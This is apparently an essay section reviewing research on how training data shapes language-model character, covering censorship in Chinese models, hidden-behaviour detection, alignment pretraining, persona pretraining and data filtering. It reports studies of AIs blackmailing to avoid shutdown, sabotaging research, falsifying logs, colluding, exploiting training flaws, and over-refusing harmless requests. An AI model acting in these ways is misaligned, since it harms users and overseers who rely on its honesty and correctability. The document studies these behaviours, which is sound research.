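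In the study by Noels and colleagues, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures, but it often left out things that most other models mentioned. This finding is tentative because only nine Chinese figures had a crime or similar fact that at least 80% of the models agreed on, and because Wenxiaoyan's answers were generally short.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined omissions more closely. They took 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed, and asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on each as a social issue in China. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. The service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank for the other eight. For another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's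 keywords.

The error messages very probably came from a filter on the service. Qiu and colleagues did not compare the service with a downloaded copy, so the omissions could have come from post-training, hidden instructions or a filter. To see what was missing, they had DeepSeek-V3 write an answer from R1's reasoning. For topics about specific events, words such as "fact" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. However, V3 might have worded its answers differently even if nobody had restricted R1.

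The comparison with neutral topics is weak. No errors or omissions appeared on the 20 neutral topics, but if the true omission rate there were also 11.1%, the chance of seeing none would still be about one in ten. The neutral questions also left out the words "in China", so they differed from the others in wording as well as sensitivity. A better test would use several hundred pairs of questions, such as one about a factory accident in China and one about the same kind of accident in Brazil.

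The keyword measure also misses stock answers. An answer that repeats the official position on Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so it does not count as an omission. Estimates of DeepSeek's strictness therefore depend heavily on the questions and on what researchers count:

| Study and model | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, R1 | 646 topics from censored articles | Error or blank reply | 1.9% |
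| Qiu and colleagues, R1 | The same | None of the topic's keywords in the answer | 11.1% |
| Pan and Xu, DeepSeek | 145 questions on Chinese politics | Refusal | About 36% |
| Naseh and colleagues, R1 | 2,880 questions in 96 sensitive categories | Refusal or stock answer | 100% in 66 categories |

The language of the questions can matter a great deal when researchers measure slant instead of refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, scores how many Communist Party talking points a model's answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this Chinese-made model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes an earlier CAISI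 evaluation in which DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

The difference between Kimi's Chinese and English answers could come from Chinese text in the corpus, as Waight and colleagues' tests of American assistants would suggest. It could also come from stricter post-training in Chinese, the language of the users the Measures cover. For now, there is a good case that developers' choices cause the refusals, but a much weaker one that they cause the slant.

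### A trace of post-training in Qwen2.5

Some evidence from Qwen2.5 doesn't depend on counting refusals. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tuned a base model to reproduce the internal activations of its post-trained version on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should match the post-trained model except where that model does something unusual that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

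They then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. One of their scores for each prompt adds up the mismatch over all the layers of the network:

mismatch = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the copy's activations and the post-trained model's)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518, with a mismatch about five standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts. In the same test on a Llama 2 pair, the group fell below the average for ordinary prompts. The signal for an early 7B DeepSeek model was much weaker, at 0.9 standard deviations on this score and 1.8 on another.

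This suggests that post-training affected Qwen's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differently from its answers on other topics, which fits the shift in its answers about disputes between countries. It doesn't show that Alibaba intended this, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 is also an imperfect control because it was probably trained on far less Chinese political text than Qwen, so the two pairs differ in corpus as well as post-training. A base model trained on a lot of text about a topic may change more on that topic during post-training than one trained on very little. An American model trained on plenty of Chinese text would be a better control.

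The method also cannot detect a general change in character. If post-training had made Qwen more deferential in every conversation, its answers to the ordinary prompts would have been more deferential, and the copy would have learned this too. The mismatch on Chinese politics is therefore evidence of a change specific to that topic, but not evidence that the rest of the character stayed the same.

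### A rule about topics or a different character

An AI assistant can follow a rule about Tiananmen Square without changing character, just as a shop assistant can follow a rule about discussing a lawsuit. The persona-transfer account is about character, so we learn little about it from a rule like this. If the AI assistant had instead taken on the character of an official spokesman, we would expect it to show other traits as well, such as deference to authority and a general reluctance to criticise institutions.

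There is also an intermediate possibility, in which sensitive topics switch the model to another character. R1's stock answers point in this direction. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote in the first person plural about what "we firmly believe" and praised the leadership of the Communist Party. An assistant that merely avoided the topic would have no need for this voice. The three possibilities make different predictions:

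| Test | Rule about topics | New character | Character that appears on certain topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on whether to report a dishonest manager | No change | More deferential | No change |
| A request to criticise an invented mayor in an unnamed country | No change | More reluctant | A change only if the model treats it as a sensitive topic |
| An ordinary question straight after a sensitive one | No change | As deferential as elsewhere | The official voice may continue for a while |

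The persona selection model does not always predict that training on restricted answers will produce a new character. The earlier calculation with odds can also be used to compare an official spokesman with an ordinary assistant that has a rule about Taiwan. Both would give the official answer on Taiwan, so examples of that answer don't favour either. Suppose the corpus makes the spokesman 100 times as plausible as the assistant, but each ordinary training example is 2% less likely to come from the spokesman than from the assistant. After 228 ordinary examples the two are about equally plausible, and after 1,000 the odds are about 6 million to 1 for the assistant with a rule. A developer who mixes a few restricted answers into a lot of ordinary training should therefore get an assistant with a rule, while one who trains on restricted answers alone might get a spokesman.

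Naseh and colleagues used a mixture of this kind. They added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 assistant on them. The assistant then restricted 95.5% of its answers to 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. The restriction spread to other sensitive Chinese topics. The assistant also skipped its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions, which is a change in format. The experiment did not measure values or deference.

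Researchers can also test the reverse, by checking whether a model trained to copy the rest of an assistant's behaviour picks up the restriction too. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of China-related and control questions. The new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. We would expect this if the restriction were a separate rule. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and answers about finance may show too little of a character for the new model to learn it.

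Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning copies of one base model on three sets of examples that share the same ordinary dialogues. The first set would add official answers on sensitive Chinese topics, the second would add equally formulaic answers on a harmless topic such as bridge-building, and the third would add nothing. They would then ask each copy for workplace advice, responses to complaints, and opinions about invented institutions. If only the first copy became more deferential, the political restriction would have changed the model's character too. If the second changed just as much, the cause would be training on formulaic answers in general.

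Researchers should repeat the test with fewer ordinary dialogues, since the calculation predicts that a new character is more likely under that condition. The test also needs enough questions to detect a modest change. If deferential answers rose from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent questions per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

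## Small models trained with text about AI removed or added

Qwen and Llama differ in corpus, architecture, tokenizer, post-training and applicable law, but researchers who train their own models can change the corpus alone. If two models differ only in one slice of their pretraining text, that slice is responsible for any difference in behavior larger than the chance variation between training runs. The researchers also know what text the models were trained on and whether it included other models' answers.

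The drawbacks are that such models are small, because training from scratch is expensive, and that each experiment tests only the edited text. Text about AI is a sensible place to start because developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI. If the persona selection model is right, the AIs in the corpus should then influence how the assistant behaves, and a corpus that often depicts AIs as scheming might produce an assistant that schemes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misaligned behaviour means acting against the intentions of developers and users, for example by resisting shutdown.

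### How the corpora differed

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on 500 billion tokens of English web text. A midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens followed, with longer and better documents and enough multiple-choice questions to teach the models that format. A full run cost about $35,000. The main experiment had four versions:

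- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- The filtered model read the same text with most discussion of AI removed.
- The good-AI model read the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents in which AIs behave well, about 1% of the total.
- The bad-AI model read the unfiltered text plus the same amount about AIs that behave badly.

The keyword filter dropped any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "LLM", or that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team wanted it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AIs and other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. It removed 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text, and the team replaced what was removed by repeating documents from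 the remaining text.

This filter was deliberately crude. It removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on professional networking, and much of the other text it removed was ordinary technical writing about machine learning. Because the filter removed so much harmless text along with the text about scheming AI, the filtering comparison is harder to interpret than the ones in which the team only added documents.

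The added documents were based on questions from the test. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts about AI safety and wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each of them, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction. The team wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so that they could test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

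### Scores in every version

The team told each base model that it was an AI, asked it to pick an option by letter, and averaged the results over four layouts and both orders of the options. They also trained versions with only about 500 million tokens of the added documents, introduced either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end. Other versions combined good-AI documents with filtering. The table gives the percentage of bad actions. The assistants are the same models after post-training, with no system prompt describing their character.

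| Corpus | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Unfiltered, good AI throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Unfiltered, good AI in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Unfiltered, good AI at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
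| Filtered, good AI throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Filtered, good AI in midtraining | 2.3 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 16.1 |
| Filtered, good AI at the end | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| Unfiltered, bad AI throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Unfiltered, bad AI in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Unfiltered, bad AI at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect in the main experiment, cutting bad choices from 45% to 9%. They worked just as well on the textbook questions. Filtering helped much less. O'Brien, one of the paper's authors, says its benefit was modest, so the team did not make it a central recommendation.

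The team trained only one model per version, so their margins of error, mostly one or two percentage points, account for variation in the layout of the questions but not for random differences between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to be chance, but the bad-AI model's rise from 45% to 51% could easily be, particularly as its score on the textbook questions did not change.

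The unfiltered base model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position instead of content. This pulls its averaged score towards 50% and may exaggerate the benefit of filtering. It does not undermine the main result, because the good-AI documents also cut the filtered model's score, from 31% to 4%.

These numbers allow a rough test of the strong claim that a character's share of the text sets the odds that the model plays it. Suppose a base model chooses the bad action as often as the AIs in the relevant text do. For the score to fall from 44.7% to 9.2%, the good-AI documents would have to amount to about 3.9 times the relevant text already in the corpus. Adding the same quantity of bad-AI documents should have raised the score to 89%, but it reached only 51%. By the same reasoning, bad-AI documents added later should have produced scores of 93% in midtraining and 99% at the end,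 but the actual scores were 67% and 74%.

So the simplest form of the strong claim fails here, although the effect is in the direction it predicts. The failure may be partly due to something peculiar to this experiment. The bad-AI model's score dropped sharply early in midtraining even though the share of bad-AI documents stayed the same, and the team has no good explanation for the drop.

### What survived post-training

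All the models then went through the same post-training, which used about 2.15 million example dialogues followed by preference training. Both stages included safety examples. The good-AI assistant still chose the bad action 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered one. When a system prompt described the assistants as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

The gap between these two base models was 2.08 in log-odds. After post-training, it was 1.59 with a system prompt that described the model only as an AI assistant, the closest match to the base models' prompt. By the earlier calculation, identical post-training would leave the gap unchanged, so a reduction of about a quarter is fairly close to the prediction. The comparison is only approximate, though, because these are log-odds of averages over thousands of different questions.

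The bad-AI model does not fit the calculation. Its score fell from 51% to 27%, which made it better behaved than the unfiltered assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour represents that behaviour more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. But the models trained on bad-AI documents late stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 45% and 46%, so the timing also seems to matter.

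The good-AI model got slightly worse after post-training, going from 9% to 13%. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests from users, and the test, which covers deception and power-seeking. Because post-training hardly addressed the tested behaviour, more targeted safety training might have left a much smaller difference between the models.

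These scores measure default behaviour, since the prompts identify the model as an AI but don't specify what kind. Two smaller experiments bear on other meanings of "available". In the first, a reversal test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the assistants on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code to see whether each would drift back towards its base model's score. The assistants roughly kept their post-training scores.

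This result is not very informative for the unfiltered and filtered models, because post-training had changed them so little that there was hardly anything to reverse. The bad-AI model is a better case because post-training had shifted it by 24 percentage points. It did not shift back, which counts against the idea that a corpus keeps pulling a model back to its original character. But training on quizzes and code may not affect this part of what a model has learned, and training on examples of bad behaviour would have been a tougher test.

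The second experiment came closer to testing how easily the models could be trained. The team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such training is known to make models behave badly in general. All four became broadly harmful, and no corpus consistently protected against this. But the team measured only the result of the full training, and enough examples can outweigh a real difference in starting odds, as in the invented case of the professional and the spokesman. Counting how many examples each model needed before becoming broadly harmful would have been more informative.

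### OpenAI's follow-up

A 6.9-billion-parameter model answering two-option questions is very different from the assistants people use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of bad-AI documents, and a third on neither.

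OpenAI then gave all three the same reasoning training, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. It left out safety training because that could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models ended up equally capable. The researchers tested them in three settings and let them reason before answering or acting.

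**Multiple-choice questions.** On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained with good-AI documents did best and the one trained with bad-AI documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose well far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

Seven chat tests covered such things as deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, following OpenAI's rules for its models, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five tests. The good-AI model did better on the blackmail test, and the bad-AI model on difficult dilemmas about human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of texts.

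The tasks with tools gave the models chances to break rules secretly, or to cheat on programming problems they could not solve honestly. Of the three models, the good-AI model did best on two tasks, which tested for colluding with another AI and for falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document. On average, the three did not differ significantly.

In the chat tests other than blackmail, behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, and this improvement was larger than any effect of the documents. All of these results concern default behaviour. OpenAI did not measure how easily a prompt or further training could bring out a different character.

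### Why the results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Timing of the documents | Throughout, in midtraining only, or at the end | After standard pretraining |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 500 million late | 340 million tokens |
| Post-training | Dialogues and preference training, with some safety examples | Reasoning training without safety examples |
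| Tests | Questions that match the documents, and textbook questions on similar themes | The same questions, plus chat and tasks with tools |
| Meaning of "available" | Default behaviour, with smaller tests of reversal and ease of training | Default behaviour |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On the questions they shared, both found an effect in the same direction. Tice and colleagues did not run realistic chat or tool tests on their main models, which were too small for complex tasks, so they have no result that contradicts OpenAI's.

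Timing and amount probably explain little of the difference. Tice and colleagues trained some models on 500 million tokens of documents at the end, much as OpenAI did, and after post-training they still differed, 15% against 46%. OpenAI acknowledges, though, that 340 million tokens may be too few for a larger model.

How closely the test resembles the documents matters more. OpenAI ran every test on the same three models, so size, timing and post-training did not vary between tests, yet the effect was clear on the matched questions, smaller on the textbook questions, and mostly absent elsewhere. Tice and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in a side experiment, in which they added 881 million tokens of fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the scores much less than the documents about dilemmas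 did. If the model had learned a generally good AI character from whatever it read, the stories should have helped more.

The effects of the remaining differences, size and post-training, are harder to separate. OpenAI's model was larger and also went through reinforcement learning, so either could have shrunk the gap on the shared questions. Geodesic Research, the organisation in Cambridge, England, where several of the original authors work, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once models go through commercial post-training. It is concentrating on midtraining instead of full pretraining runs.

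### A different character, or a more noticeable topic

Tice and colleagues explain their result by proposing that a base model playing an AI character draws on the text about AIs in its training data, and that the added documents changed how it predicts an AI will behave. For its own chat results, OpenAI suggests another explanation, that the documents make the subject of AI misbehaviour more salient whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. A model that more readily recognises an opportunity to deceive someone might then learn good conduct faster during reinforcement learning.

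If documents teach a model a character, the bad-AI documents should make the model worse. If documents only draw attention to the topic, the bad-AI documents should help about as much as the good-AI ones.

OpenAI's chat results support the salience explanation, since models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untouched one. Tice and colleagues' chat results also support it, because their bad-AI assistant did better than the unfiltered one. The multiple-choice scores in both studies support the character explanation, or at least show that the content of the documents matters, because good and bad documents moved the scores in opposite directions. Salience alone also can't explain why an assistant did worse after post-training when the bad-AI documents came late in training.

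Personality questionnaires suggest that any change of character was narrow. In the base models, training on the good-AI documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly affected broader traits such as extraversion or openness. Post-training then removed most of the difference. The models most likely learned how an AI acts in a certain kind of written dilemma and became more sensitive to the subject, which is much less than acquiring a complete character.

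A third set of documents that described the same dilemmas at the same length, without revealing what the AI chose, could separate the explanations more cleanly. If this set improved OpenAI's chat scores as much as the other two did, salience would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need to check whether the documents had merely taught the model to recognise a test, a possibility OpenAI raises.

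### Evidence from larger models

The main evidence that text about AI can change behaviour in realistic tasks comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of Claude's character and values. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

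Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in situations its safety training didn't cover. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a test scenario when the AI there had a name other than Claude, which supports this view. The topic was equally prominent under either name, so a difference in character is the more natural explanation.

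Several things could reconcile this with OpenAI's result. Anthropic's documents explained a character's reasons and inner life at length, whereas OpenAI's described choices in particular dilemmas. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. But Kutasov and colleagues compared their documents only with no documents, not with documents about badly behaved AIs, so some of the fall in blackmail could be due to salience too.

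Anthropic has also published an experiment that comes close to testing ease of training. Researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its own specification, which describes how it should behave, and then fine-tuned it on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behaviour. For every number of examples they tried, this model behaved better in tasks with tools than one fine-tuned on the examples alone. It also needed far fewer examples to reach a given level. We would expect this pattern if the documents had raised the odds of the intended character before fine-tuning.

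In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, and another described clerks who maximise profit. The team trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples fit both principles, the difference came from the documents, as the persona selection model predicts.

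The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed it in conversation. The documents had therefore done very little to increase the number of opposite examples needed to change the model's default. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's weak results, though Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once.

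*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a model says and what it does. Documents taught the model to say that exploiting flaws in its training tasks is compatible with being a well-behaved AI. If the model had absorbed this, learning to exploit such flaws should not have made it misbehave in other ways. The documents did not prevent this wider misbehaviour, but a prompt during training that presented the exploits as acceptable did.

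*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, got better results from documents. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave only in a specially labelled mode. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that label in the system prompt, and tested it without the label. Outside the subject of the advice, it misbehaved 17% of the time on average, compared with 41% for a model that had the same label in its prompts but had not been trained on the documents. So at this size, text about AI affected what the model learned from later training. The result did not hold reliably for models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and a simple instruction in the training prompts worked at least as well as the documents.

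## Small models trained with a chosen character added or harmful text removed

The documents that Tice and colleagues and OpenAI added to their corpora mostly described how AIs behave in difficult situations. A more direct test of the persona selection model is to write the desired character into the corpus as a speaker. If post-training selects from the characters that a model learned in pretraining, it should easily select this one, along with its values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes such an experiment.

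### Writing a character into the corpus

The character's values came from a constitution of 35 short articles. The one on manipulation, for example, allows people to influence others through evidence and argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The team built the corpus in four steps:

1. They took 500 billion tokens from the public text mix behind OLMo 3 and had a classifier score each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).
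2. They selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus an equal amount of harmless text. This came to 51 million documents, about 10% of the total.
3. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the constitution and each selected document up to a random point. Qwen wrote a short first-person reflection on what it had read so far. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.
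4. They inserted each reflection at that point, after a special marker that later also introduced the assistant's replies. The model learned to predict both the document and the reflection, but could not use the reflection to predict the rest of the document.

They trained five versions of the model:

- The plain version had no reflections.
- The filtered version learned nothing from the documents that scored 3 or more.
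- The early version had reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late version had the same reflections, but only in a final stage of pretraining.
- The combined version had them throughout and again at the end.

The team did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. They then post-trained all versions on the same 300,000 short exchanges, a tenth of them about safety. Qwen3.5 also wrote the replies in these exchanges, in the same character's voice.

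### Early reflections changed values more than late ones

To measure how well the models followed the constitution, the team wrote 678 questions, each with four reasonable-sounding actions, only one of which fits the constitution. The models answered without seeing the constitution. At the larger size, the early version chose correctly 66.7% of the time and the plain version 55.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. A strong Qwen model got 94% of a sample right. Late reflections made little difference.

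A second test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In each, the model chose between two actions, and the test measured how often it chose one involving misbehaviour such as deception or power-seeking. The larger early version did so 18 percentage points less often than the plain version, but the plain version behaved best on dilemmas about accepting human correction.

The early version's lead on the harder tests grew with scale:

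| Lead of the early version, in percentage points | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, over the late version | About 4 | 19 |
| Dilemmas, over the plain version | About 2 | 18 |
| Hardest constitution questions, over the late version | About 7 | 14 |
| Hardest constitution questions, over the plain version | About 6 | 18 |

This result is encouraging for shaping a character during pretraining, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text and about five times as many reflections, so we can't tell which of model size, amount of text and number of reflections mattered. The margins of error don't cover chance differences between training runs. The early and late versions also differ in more than timing, because the late version's final stage took nearly three times as many steps as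 the ordinary one it replaced.

Late reflections were enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The late and combined versions resisted them better than the early version. Conduct in a familiar kind of situation may therefore be easier to add late than general values. This would fit the results of Tice and colleagues, whose late documents worked about as well as early ones on questions closely related to the documents. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining and also found benefits from starting early, either at the beginning or a fifth of the way through.

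The team also used the dilemmas to rank each model's values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the early and combined versions. In the other three, learning and creativity ranked highest, although the constitution mentions neither. The new rankings were closer to those of six well-known assistants, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. If Qwen3.5 shares those assistants' priorities, the reflections may have passed them on.

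### An available character is not automatically selected

The early version had an advantage on the dilemmas only when the post-training replies matched the planted character. The advantage did not appear when the team repeated the post-training with the same prompts but the original replies, most of which came from OpenAI's chatbots. Using the same marker in pretraining and post-training had only a small effect.

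The jailbreak results are weaker evidence, although they look even more dramatic. Attacks on the combined version succeeded 12% of the time after matched post-training and 39% after the other kind. But the matched replies made every version more robust, including the plain one, which had no planted character, so much of the improvement probably came from the replies themselves.

The earlier calculation with odds shows why it matters whether the example replies match the planted character. In an invented case, the character starts with odds of 1 to 9 against the other voices the assistant might have. If each matching reply multiplies those odds by 1.5, the character becomes more likely than all the other voices combined after six examples. If the replies come from another chatbot and each multiplies the odds by 0.9, they fall to 1 to 74 after 20 examples. The model can still play the character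 then, but rarely does so by default.

The measured scores don't fit this calculation perfectly. Before post-training, the larger early model scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the plain one scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The calculation predicts that identical post-training would leave this gap unchanged in log-odds, but it grew from 0.11 to 0.49. On the dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 to 18.2 percentage points.

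The way the team tested the base models may explain this. They asked the questions in plain text, without the marker that had introduced the reflections, so little in the prompt suggested that the planted character should answer. The early model may have learned the character well, but its answers may have blended those of many speakers, as may have happened with Qwen's base model on disputes between countries. Repeating the test with the marker would help settle this. If the gap was still small, it would be more likely that matched replies are stronger evidence for a character the model has already learned.

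Another experiment shows more directly that the assistant drew on the planted character. The reflections and the matched replies often cited articles of the constitution by number. The team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, and repeated this for five articles. The early version still cited the omitted articles at 21% of its usual rate on average. The plain version, which had never encountered these articles, never cited them. The early version must have learned to cite them from the reflections and carried this over to its role as an assistant.

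It is less clear what the reflections and matched replies need to have in common. Qwen3.5 wrote both, so they share its style and vocabulary as well as the constitution's values. Having another company's model write the replies from the same constitution would test whether shared values are enough. The plain version was also post-trained on Qwen's replies, so Qwen influenced all five assistants.

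Once selected, the character's values were fairly durable. The team trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, which made all of them worse on both tests of values, but the early and combined versions kept their lead. They also kept their lead after the team removed the direction in the models' internal activity that produces refusals, although this made every version vulnerable to jailbreaks. These are fairly mild tests of whether the values can be reversed, and training on examples of the opposite values would be a harder one.

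### Evidence that the speaker matters

The experiments with documents about AI left open whether such text teaches a character or just makes a topic more noticeable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has some evidence for the first explanation. One variant used third-person reflections, and another replaced the reflections with short summaries of the documents. Both scored close to the plain version on the constitution questions. If drawing attention to values were enough, third-person reflections should have helped about as much as first-person ones.

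The team ran these variants only at the smaller size, where the effects were modest. In the main runs at that size, the early version answered 37% of the constitution questions correctly, and the plain version answered 26% correctly, barely above guessing. The comparison would be much more convincing if it held at 3 billion parameters.

### What removing harmful text does

Developers commonly remove harmful text before pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a recent model's corpus. If the strong claim is true, such filtering should make hostile and abusive characters less likely by default.

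In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, filtering did little to improve the model's values. At the larger size, the filtered version did no better on the dilemmas than the plain one. At the smaller size, the filtered version answered 30% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 26% for the plain version, and the margins of error overlapped.

The design of the filter makes this a weak test. The team left the harmful documents in the training batches and only stopped the model from learning to predict them, so it still processed them as context. This probably didn't matter, because each of these documents had its own training window and so couldn't influence other text. The bigger problem is that the classifier also flagged a lot of harmless text, so the model didn't learn to predict that either. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents with the highest harm score, it rated only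 2.7% as severe and 61% as harmless or nearly so. Nobody measured how much harmful text the classifier missed.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rephrasing harmful documents instead of deleting them, and adding explanations of the harm, so that a model still learns the historical and scientific facts they contain. The resulting model, SafeLM, resisted jailbreaks better than the small models with reflections, but it refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for those models. When the reflections team applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17% and more attacks succeeded. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore came from its original post-training, not the rewritten corpus.

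Filtering can also remove knowledge that a model needs to behave well. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters after post-training. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making it less toxic.

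The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of texts about demographic groups. Steering here pushes the model away from a direction associated with toxicity.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
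| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The base model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic, as the strong claim predicts, but it was less toxic than the clean model after every treatment. Preference training lowered its score by 22 points and the clean model's by only 2.5. In the odds calculation, the 4chan text worsened the starting odds but made each training example shift them more. A corpus can therefore make a character more common by default and easier to suppress.

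Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so training can target it without changing much else. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity did detect toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data. Tice and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why their model trained on stories of bad AIs behaved well after post-training.

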